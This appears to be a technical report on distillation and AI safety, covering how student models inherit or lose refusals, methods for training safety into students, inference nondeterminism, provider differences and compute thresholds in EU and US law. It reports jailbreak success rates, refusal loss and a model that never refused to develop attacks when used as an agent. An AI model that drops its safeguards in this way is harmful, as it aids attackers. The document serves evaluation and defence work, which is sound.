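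Readers of a distilled model's trace should therefore not assume that a long discussion of risks produced the final decision. They can check by cutting the trace at several points and letting the model finish it again. If the outcome is already fixed after the first sentence, the rest explains little about the decision. Researchers who study refusal or deception in R1's students should also repeat their main result on a model that had its own reinforcement learning and safety training. Otherwise, they may be describing an effect of distillation rather than reasoning models in general.

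### Distilling safety on purpose

Distillation can also improve safety if the developer chooses the data for that purpose. In deliberative alignment, a strong reasoning model receives a harmful or harmless prompt with the relevant safety rules, and writes out how the rules apply. The developer filters these reasoning traces and trains the student on them without the rules in the prompt, so the student learns to recall and apply the rules by itself. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b this way, and then used reinforcement learning.

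How well distillation makes a student safe depends on the pair of models. Pathmanathan and Huang tested seven teachers with six students. Larger teachers gave safer answers, but they weren't always better at making students safe. Smaller teachers did more damage to their students' general ability. A Qwen student with 14 billion parameters lost 48% to 57% of its score on general tests after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters. Almost all the teachers were themselves students of R1, which may limit how far the results apply to stronger teachers.

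The students also seemed safer than they did from a single answer, since on many prompts where one attempt was unsafe, most of eight attempts were safe. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore generated eight answers and chose the one whose internal numbers least resembled the original model's. Successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on three tests, but general ability fell by 8% on mathematics and 11% on exam questions, and generating eight answers takes much more computation than generating one.

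The student can also write its own safety data. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, told reasoning models that a prompt was harmful and that they should refuse it. They kept the traces that a safety filter accepted, then trained each model on its own traces without that instruction. The table compares this method with training on two existing sets of safety data from larger teachers. The score combines the rates of harmful answers on three tests with the rate of refusing harmless prompts, so lower is better.

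| Student | Before | SafeChain (teacher's data) | STAR-1 (teacher's data) | Student's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 45.3 | 41.9 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 | 37.6 | 25.6 | 17.4 |

Data from teacher models ranged from very useful to harmful. On the larger Qwen3-4B, STAR-1 improved the score from 22.6 to 20.4, while SafeChain worsened it to 31.6. STAR-1 has only 1,000 carefully selected examples, which fits with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the choice of refusals matters a great deal. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because each method used its own training settings. Training on data it wrote itself barely lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter student's average on reasoning tests, from 64.9 to 64.4.

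On-policy distillation can work in a similar way. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher that refused everything by adding a refusal direction to a copy of the student. The student then wrote answers to 100 harmful prompts, and training moved it towards the teacher only on 50 tokens typical of refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate of harmful requests over seven tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, with no loss of general ability on average. On Llama-3-8B, it fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. Because the teacher also refuses harmless requests, anyone who uses this method should check that the student hasn't learned to refuse them too.

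### Removing knowledge with a fresh student

Distillation might also help to remove dangerous knowledge. Training can stop a model from showing such knowledge but leave much of it in the weights, and further training may bring it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), an earlier paper that Cloud and colleagues discuss, proposes distilling such a model into a student that starts with random weights. The student has never held the knowledge and sees only outputs in which the teacher doesn't use it, so later training should have nothing to recover.

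Cloud and colleagues, who study subliminal learning, warn that this method might fail if the teacher and student have similar base models, because unwanted traits could pass to the student even through clean text. A copy of the same base model would also contain the unwanted knowledge from the start. The student therefore has to start from random weights, so the developer has to pay for a full pretraining run as well as for running the teacher. LoRA training on 10,000 examples costs very little by comparison.

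### A checklist for developers and auditors

1. **Find out whether teacher and student share a base model.** Product names aren't enough, as the case of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o shows. If the two share a base, filtering the data can't rule out inherited traits. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) recommends testing the student with deliberate attacks whenever the teacher comes from outside, and especially in this case. If the bases differ, hidden traits are less likely, but the student can still lose refusals.

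2. **Test refusals before and after distillation.** Use the same prompts, judge, chat format and system prompt each time, and then repeat the test with other system prompts. Include harmless requests that sound sensitive, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The test has to be large enough. With 200 prompts, a rise in unsafe answers from 5% to 8% could easily be chance, but with 3,150 prompts it would be about five times the standard error. Sample several answers to each prompt, since a single safe answer may be luck.

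3. **Train a control without the teacher.** It should start from the same model and use the same prompts, format and training settings, but with answers from another source. Gemma's failure rate on SORRY-Bench rose by 35 points after distillation and by 37 without a teacher, so replacing the teacher wouldn't have solved the problem. To check for a particular trait, use a second control whose teacher lacks that trait. Repeat each run with several random seeds, because a single run of the deletion experiment could have shown a rate of 9% or 60%.

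4. **Record where the data came from.** The record should give the teacher's exact version and base model, its system prompt, any extra training it had, and the share of its output that each filter rejected. If someone later finds a fault in a teacher, these records make it possible to identify every student that learned from it, including students of its students.

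## Testing the version that is deployed

A safety test is useful only if the model under test behaves like the one people use. The two can differ even when they share a name and, in most of these cases, the same weights:

- the other requests in the batch
- the number format, such as 8 bits per weight instead of 16
- the serving software, which formats the prompt and decides how many experts run
- the provider, since many companies may serve the same open weights
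- the filters around the model, which can block a request or an answer
- the model itself, if a smaller or distilled variant answers under the same family name

A different batch usually changes only the wording of an answer. A different variant can change anything, including what the model refuses.

### Why one model gives different answers to the same prompt

Servers normally choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

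Even at a temperature of zero, a model often gives different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 80 different answers from sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a sparse Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters at that setting. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

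The differences start with rounding. Chips store only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip rounds every result to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

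Many engineers blame the chip's parallel cores, which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines found that this isn't the cause, because a server that processes exactly the same batch twice normally gets exactly the same numbers. The batch is what changes:

1. The number of people using the service at that moment determines the size of the batch.
2. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. In a small one some cores would be idle, so the software splits each long sum among several cores and then adds up the parts.
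3. Splitting the sum changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding.
4. The small differences pass through all the layers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one comes out on top.
5. The model continues from the new token, so the rest of the answer may be different too.

The remedy is batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But the server was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 short requests on a dense model with 8 billion parameters, though Thinking Machines had done little to optimize the software.

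DeepSeek built batch invariance into the software for its V4 models. For attention, one core normally processes a user's whole text. When so few texts are left that most cores would be idle, a second routine spreads each text over several cores but keeps the original order of additions. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the overhead for decoding negligible but gives no figure. DeepSeek also stopped splitting sums in most matrix multiplications, and it reports that its replacement is at least as fast as the usual method in most major cases.

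DeepSeek aimed to get the same numbers, bit for bit, in training and in serving. A mismatch between the two can derail reinforcement learning even in a dense model, which has no router. When Thinking Machines trained a small Qwen model without correcting for the mismatch, its reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the training and serving programs produced identical results, and also when the researchers kept the mismatch but corrected for it mathematically. A company that downloads V4 and serves it with other software has no guarantee that its numbers will match those from training.

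### How routing can enlarge a rounding difference

A tiny difference in a dense layer's input normally makes only a tiny difference in its output, but in a mixture-of-experts layer it can change which experts the router picks, and the output can then change much more. In the four-expert layer from earlier, experts 1 and 4 processed the token, and one entry of the token's list came out as 3.69. Suppose expert 2 scores 0.7310, just behind expert 4's 0.7311, and would output 2.0 for this entry instead of expert 4's −1.0. If rounding moves one of the scores by 0.0002 and reverses their order, expert 2 replaces expert 4 and contributes about 0.91 instead of −0.45, so the entry becomes 5.05. If the same rounding difference had left the order unchanged, the entry would have changed by less than 0.001.

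Close calls like this may be rare for any one token but common over a whole answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has learned routers in 58 of its 61 layers, so it makes 58,000 selections while writing 1,000 tokens. If rounding changed one selection in 10,000, about six tokens in an answer of that length would go to a different expert in some layer. Most of these switches probably matter less than the one in the example, because the expert that drops out is the lowest-scoring of six, and Zhuo and colleagues found that the smallest contributor to a feature usually adds almost nothing.

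It is uncertain how much routing adds to the problem in practice. Thinking Machines ran its test of 1,000 answers only on a sparse model, so the result doesn't separate the effect of switching experts from that of ordinary rounding. Running the test on a dense model of similar quality would help, as would logging which experts are used in two runs and checking whether those choices diverge before the text does.

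Batch-invariant arithmetic removes the rounding differences, but the same prompt can still produce different outputs if the server adjusts its routing to the rest of the batch, as the method of Oncescu and colleagues does.

### The same weights from different providers

Software differences can have much larger effects than rounding. The best public measurements concern tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to have other software run a search or open a file. A call must have the right fields in the right format, or the other software will reject it.

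vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Moonshot's Kimi K2 with vLLM, the open-source serving program. On a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own API produced 1,286 valid tool calls. The same model on vLLM produced 218. Three faults in the handling of text accounted for most of the difference:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its turn, so the model often just continued the user's text.
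- It converted empty messages into a list, and fragments of code ended up in the prompt.
- It discarded otherwise usable calls if their identification numbers had a slightly unusual format.

After repairs, vLLM produced 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325 attempts. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools the user hadn't offered. Moonshot's API blocks these calls with an extra component that restricts which tokens the model can choose, and vLLM had no equivalent. Part of the official API's perfect record therefore comes from software outside the model, which isn't included with the downloaded weights.

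Moonshot AI has run the same kind of test on many companies that serve its models. The table shows selected results from its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, dated 15 November 2025. Agreement is an F1 score that measures whether a provider's version calls a tool on the same requests as the official API.

| Model and provider | Tool calls | Agreement | Calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-0905, official API | 1,274 | 84% (average of reruns) | 100% |
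| K2-0905, DeepInfra | 1,365 | at least 80% | 100% |
| K2-0905, Together | 1,266 | at least 80% | 72% |
| K2-0905, Groq | 1,042 | 70% | 100% |
| K2-0905, Nebius | 644 | 51% | 84% |
| K2 Thinking, official API | 1,958 | 76% (average of reruns) | 100% |
| K2 Thinking, DeepInfra | 2,071 | at least 73% | 87% |
| K2 Thinking, Chutes | 3,657 | 68% | 83% |

The reruns are the most useful part of the method, because without them a provider's score of 75% would look like a serious fault. Even the official API matches its own earlier answers only 76% or 84% of the time, since the model picks tokens at random. Moonshot therefore accepts any provider that scores above 73% for K2 Thinking or 80% for K2-0905, slightly below the lowest scores from its own reruns.

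A provider could also get a fairly high agreement score just by calling a tool on every request. For K2 Thinking, that would score about 66% over the 4,000 requests, and Chutes did barely better at 68%. A provider that does well on one model may also do worse on another. All of DeepInfra's tool calls were valid for K2-0905, but 13% were invalid for K2 Thinking. These companies may have fixed their faults since then.

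By April 2026 Moonshot had expanded the check to six tests. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many early complaints came from users who had chosen the wrong settings, such as temperature, but that differences between Moonshot's API and those of other providers were widespread. The new tests include a mathematics contest, because very long answers expose faults in the KV cache and damage from low-precision number formats that short answers hide. All six tests together take about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. At $2 per chip-hour, those 240 chip-hours cost $480, which any serious provider can afford.

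None of the six tests measures refusals. This gap matters because the faults that break tool calls could also affect refusals. Budathoki and colleagues' results suggest that a model's refusals depend partly on the markers in its prompt, and a missing marker was the main fault in vLLM's first attempt.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, avoids the problem by downloading open weights and running them on its own servers. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese company's model, CAISI cautions that tests through the public APIs might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. CAISI's results therefore describe the downloaded model well but may not apply to people who use it through a provider.

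### Reusing a larger model's evaluation

A user of a closed service may not know which model is answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a mini version of each model takes over once a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* similarly describes GPT-5.4 mini as the fallback for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A tester who sends hundreds of prompts through the app could reach the limit and finish the test on a different model.

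Developers don't always run every safety test on every variant. According to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, Google had tested the larger Gemini 3 Pro for critical capability levels, which are thresholds of dangerous ability in areas such as cyberattacks, and found that it reached none. Because Flash is less capable than Pro, Google relied on those results for Flash too. It did test Flash separately for content safety, including child safety, and compared the results with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

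Whether or not Flash is a student of Pro, a developer could use the same argument for any student. The argument is reasonable for dangerous abilities, because if the teacher can't help someone build a weapon, a weaker student probably can't either. But the student has to be weaker at the ability in question, and students sometimes outperform their teachers on particular tasks. Price matters too. Suppose a large model completes an attack in 30% of attempts, and a small one in 10% at a quarter of the price per attempt. Four attempts with the small model cost as much as one with the large model and succeed at least once 34% of the time. An attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked would therefore get slightly better value from the small model.

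A student model needs its own refusal tests, even if its teacher did well on them. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemma became less safe after learning from a much safer teacher.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) bases its assessment on tests of the older Gemini 3.7 Flash and on Google's finding that the new model has no meaningful new capabilities. This is riskier than reusing a stronger model's results, which set a rough upper limit for a weaker one. The new model could be more capable than its predecessor, so the assessment depends on how well Google checked for improvements.

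OpenAI does not run every safety test on every version of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* (2026), the model's system card, treats its safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which has the same underlying model but does more computation in parallel for each answer. The shared weights are a good reason to expect similar refusals but a weaker reason to expect equal ability, since the extra computation is meant to improve the answers. OpenAI does test Pro separately in some areas. The faster GPT-5.5 Instant has its own card, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card*, which classifies it as the first Instant model with High capability in both cybersecurity and biology. That classification calls for extra safeguards, so from this version on it is wrong to assume that Instant models are too weak to need them.

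### Do benchmarks flatter distilled models?

DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro about level with models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it included some whose questions aren't public. Percentages of tasks solved:

| Test | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
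|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90 | 91 | 87 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 74 | 79 | 73 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, not public) | 44 | 60 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46 | 63 | no result |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 (estimated) | 46 | 32 |

V4-Pro is close to or ahead of Opus 4.6 on the three well-known tests and far behind it on the other three. One would expect this if developers concentrate on the tests that everyone reports. Secrecy alone doesn't explain the difference, because the hacking challenges are public.

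V4 is a distilled model, since it learned from DeepSeek's own specialist models in its last stage of training, but that doesn't show that distillation caused the gap. GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same profile, and this profile may be typical of cheaper models. CAISI had found a similar contrast in late 2025, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking. K2 Thinking nearly matched GPT-5 on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro (89.3 to 89.8) but scored far lower on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks (40.0 to 73.5).

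A more specific explanation came up in July 2026, when CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so in 20 on average. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that this could explain the weakness, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and a model trained on Claude's outputs can't learn from answers that were blocked.

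This is plausible but untested. It also can't explain V4-Pro's low score on PortBench, since filters wouldn't block rewriting an ordinary program. The weakness also didn't last. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3's successor, released in October, matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks.

Independent tests therefore give good reason to distrust the published scores of distilled models, but so far no better reason than they give to distrust those of other models. To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would have to compare how distilled and ordinary models of similar size, with equal scores on public benchmarks, perform on new private tasks.

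### A minimum procedure

1. Record the exact version. For open weights, this means the file version, number format, serving program, prompt template, system prompt, temperature and number of active experts. For a closed model, it means the full version name in the API and the date. Note which filters were on. CAISI turned off the outer filters of US models to measure what they could do, then turned them on again to measure what the public could get from them.

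2. Reproduce a published score before measuring anything new. CAISI served GLM-5.2 in an 8-bit format because Z.ai appeared to do the same, and confirmed that it could match Z.ai's results on two benchmarks. Small choices matter here. Without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, the model's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower.

3. Test the model the way people use it. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI had it develop attacks as an agent. For an open model, repeat a small set of harmful and harmless requests through the most popular providers.

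4. Repeat the runs at the temperature users get, and report the spread. In the Feynman test, eight answers in 1,000 took the rare path. A tester would need about 373 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a path that rare even once. Batch-invariant software is valuable for reproducing a failure after someone finds it. At a temperature of zero, though, it gives the same answer every time, so it can't show how often users would see that failure.

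5. Treat differences between separate evaluations with caution. CAISI's July assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. The joint assessment of K3 two weeks later gave it 24. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so something in the set-up had probably changed.

6. Test again after every change. A new provider, number format, prompt template or version of the serving software calls for a short set of repeat tests, with the original system's own spread as the standard for what counts as a difference. After any distillation, run the full set of refusal tests again, even if the model keeps its name.

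## Counting training compute for legal thresholds

Most developers can choose how thoroughly to test their models, but several laws now require safety work on the most advanced ones. These laws identify such models mainly by training compute, the number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model. Sparsity and distillation both reduce training compute more than they reduce ability, so a capable model can fall below a legal threshold.

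### Why lawmakers count FLOP

A training compute threshold lets developers know before they start whether a law will apply, because they have to plan the compute in advance. Regulating dangerous abilities directly would make more sense, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even after release. A high threshold also spares smaller companies, since only a few developers can afford the largest training runs.

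The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a practical reason for using training compute. It combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes that this number is an "imperfect proxy" for ability.

| Law | Threshold | Who has the main duties | Status in December 2026 |
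|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Anyone who offers such a model in the EU | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now enforce these duties by inspecting models, restricting their sale and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Exceeding the threshold creates only a presumption that a model is among the most advanced. The developer can dispute this, and the Commission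 can also designate a model below the threshold.

California's legislature set its threshold ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires every developer above the threshold to publish a basic report with each new frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same definitions, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. Neither law explicitly lets officials designate a model that falls below the threshold. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

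### The sum for DeepSeek-V4-Pro

At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining comes to:

- V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- a dense model of the same total size: 6 × 1.6 trillion × 33 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

V4-Pro comes out 3% below the EU threshold, while the dense model would exceed all three thresholds. A dense model only as good as V4-Pro would be smaller. If V4-Pro has the sevenfold training advantage over dense models that Tian and colleagues measured, that smaller model would take about 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, still well above the EU threshold.

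The Commission's guidelines give the formula 6 × P × D, where P is the total number of parameters, but only for some large dense models. Applying it to V4-Pro would overstate the training compute by a factor of 33. The Commission's general method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, so it leaves out experts that a token doesn't use.

Other sparse models are further from the threshold. Kimi K2 comes to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and V4-Flash to 2.5 × 10²⁴. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would cross the threshold after 16 trillion tokens, about half as many as V4-Pro used.

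V4-Pro's margin is only 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Rounding in the published figures can't close it, since the unrounded values would give between 9.5 and 9.9 × 10²⁴. But the sum leaves out several kinds of work:

- **Attention over long texts.** By the rule in How To Scale Your Model, ordinary attention would add 3% to a dense model of V4-Pro's width if texts averaged about 1,800 tokens. V4-Pro's attention is cheaper than that, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model could handle a million tokens after pretraining, so some of its training texts were presumably very long.
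- **Extra prediction modules.** V4-Pro also learns to predict tokens beyond the next one. If the 49 billion parameters don't include the module for this, and it is the size of one of the model's 61 layers, it adds 1% to 2%.
- **Post-training.** At 8 FLOP per student parameter and 2 per teacher parameter, on-policy distillation would use up the margin after about 600 billion tokens if both models have 49 billion active parameters. That is less than 2% of the pretraining tokens, but a lot for this stage.
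- **Specialist teachers.** At the same 8 FLOP per parameter, ten specialists would use up the margin with 76 billion tokens each.

Together, these could easily put V4-Pro over 10²⁵ if they all count. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could report 9.7 × 10²⁴ in good faith for a model that took 1.26 × 10²⁵. Developers have to estimate compute before pretraining and keep tracking it afterwards. If the total reaches the threshold, or they learn that it will, they have two weeks to notify the Commission.

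### How distillation enters the EU count

As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, but it makes several exceptions:

| Compute | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and later training of the model itself | Yes |
| Generating training text that isn't public, including text the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights become part of this one | Yes |
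| Training a teacher used for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Generating text that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |

The compute used to train the specialists that taught V4-Pro is therefore exempt. If DeepSeek had merged the specialists by averaging their weights instead, that compute would count. Wu and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar average scores, so two models of similar ability, made with similar amounts of compute, could fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

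Suppose a student model with 50 billion active parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One trillion of those tokens come from a teacher model with 500 billion active parameters, which took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The teacher uses 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token it generates.

| Source of the teacher's text | Compute counted (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The teacher writes one trillion tokens and the developer keeps them all | 3 + 1 = 4 |
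| The teacher writes ten trillion and the developer keeps the best tenth | 3 + 10 = 13 |
| The text is already public | 3 |

Selecting the text more carefully takes the student over the threshold, while the 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the teacher isn't counted. The Commission exempts public generated text because a developer may be unable to tell it from other text online. On a literal reading, a developer could reduce its own count by publishing the text it generated. A company that buys text through an API usually doesn't know how many active parameters the teacher has, so it has to guess how much compute was used to generate the text.

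When a company modifies someone else's model, the European Commission generally treats the company as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For V4-Pro, that would be about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models.

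Distillation late in training rarely uses enough compute to come close to either figure. Thinking Machines' main on-policy run took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a two-hundredth of the lower one. The Commission expects a significant change in risk once a modification passes the one-third mark, but acknowledges that few modifications currently do. However, Budathoki and colleagues found that a much smaller modification can weaken a model's refusals.

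If the original developer distills the model, the Commission generally treats any work after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer's duties continue. It is less clear how this applies to a student model that starts from random weights, since that student has its own pretraining run.

### Distilled models in American state law

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, included a rule for modified models. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill also covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a covered model. It set the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the original model, along with a minimum training cost of $100 million.

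New York went further and named distillation. According to JD Supra's summary, the version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, or a student of such a model with a compute cost above $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million hours. One of the Commission's worked examples puts 370,000 hours on H100 chips at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, the $5 million cutoff would have corresponded to roughly 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the general threshold.

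New York soon dropped that clause. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced the whole article with one modelled on California's law; *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts its history. Neither state's law now mentions distillation. Both count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The compute behind a frontier model's weights therefore counts towards the total for a student built on those weights, but apparently not for one trained only on the frontier model's text.

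The gap matters most when the student's developer has never trained a frontier model, because that developer has no duties under either law. A company that distils its own frontier model is still a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a student that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, even if most of its customers use the student.

### Is compute still a useful first filter?

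*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes compute as an initial filter that selects models for closer scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that regulators can use compute to decide which models to examine, because it is easy to measure, but not to decide whether a model is acceptable, because it is too far removed from risk. On this view, the filter can make some mistakes, provided that regulators can correct them. The EU's rules allow for such corrections better than the state laws do, because the Commission can designate a model that falls just short of the threshold.

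Critics doubt that any fixed threshold will work for long. Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Pistillo and Villalobos identify four ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute when the model answers. *Beyond Training* found that none of the current regimes it examined imposes duties based on this last kind of compute. It suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts, though these figures are an illustration, not a measurement.

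Better algorithms also weaken a threshold every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 per year. A capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years at the slow end of that range, and 2.8 × 10²¹ at the fast end. The range is too wide for legislators to work out how quickly to lower a threshold.

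Much of the disagreement depends on which models a law is meant to catch. A threshold meant to track the most advanced models should probably rise as developers train with more compute, while one meant to prevent a particular harm, such as help with a biological weapon, should fall as that capability takes less compute to train. California's law contains both aims. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, state officials must recommend how to keep the law's definition at the frontier of AI development. The legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Compute works reasonably well for finding the first model with a new ability, but poorly for finding models distilled from it with less compute.

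### What could replace the threshold

Capability tests would catch a dangerous student model however little compute its training used. The AI Act already allows for them, since the Commission can add benchmarks to the compute threshold. But developers can't test a model before it exists, and regulators would need to agree on which tests to use. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet requested formal standards for general-purpose models. Tests are therefore better suited to a second stage, after a simpler rule has identified which developers must run them. California's officials have to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. Compute is simpler than capability tests and easier to apply before training.

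Another option is to count the teacher's compute. In the example above, this would raise the student's total from 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to exceed every threshold. But it would also push a tiny student that can do little more than sort emails over the thresholds. New York's original $5 million minimum addressed this problem, and a new clause would need something similar. Regulators would also have to decide how to treat models distilled from other distilled models, and public text whose author nobody knows.

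Heim and Koessler also discuss effective compute, which adjusts FLOP for the efficiency of the training method. With the same factor of seven for sparsity, V4-Pro would count as 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold but below the American ones. The result depends heavily on that factor, which may not hold for a model of this size.

Lawmakers could instead place duties on the developer that cover all of its models. The states already do this in part through the revenue test. New York adopted that test in place of a compute-based one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is easy to check and doesn't change when a company distils a model. But under the current laws, revenue matters only once a developer has trained a frontier model, and a revenue test would miss a well-funded laboratory with few sales.

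California may drop some of these limits. In November 2026, recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) called for baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. These are proposals, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes clear that which companies a frontier law should cover is still an open question. Covering every company would close the gap for student models, but it would give up the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is that small developers can ignore it. A narrower rule could require developers that already have frontier duties to test and report on their own distilled models. That would cover many widely used student models at little extra cost, but not those that other companies train on a frontier model's text.

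## Judging who gains access: hardware, price and open weights

Legal thresholds determine which developers have duties, while access to a model depends on its price, memory needs and licence. How much each of these matters depends on whether someone wants to use the model through an API, run it on their own hardware or modify it.

| Kind of access | What the user needs | Who can watch or stop the use |
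|---|---|---|
| Using a model through an API | Money for each token | The provider |
| Running it on one's own hardware | The weights, and enough memory for all of them | Nobody outside |
| Modifying it | The same, plus data and some training compute | Nobody outside, unless a company does the training as a service |

Sparsity saves arithmetic but not memory, so it mainly helps API users. Distillation into a smaller student saves both. People can also rent a server by the hour, which gives them control of the weights, but the cloud company knows who they are and can end the contract.

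### How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

Epoch AI's original price series tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score on each of six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. In March 2023, the cheapest model at that level was GPT-4, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored higher at 12 cents per million tokens. Across all the scores tracked, prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year.

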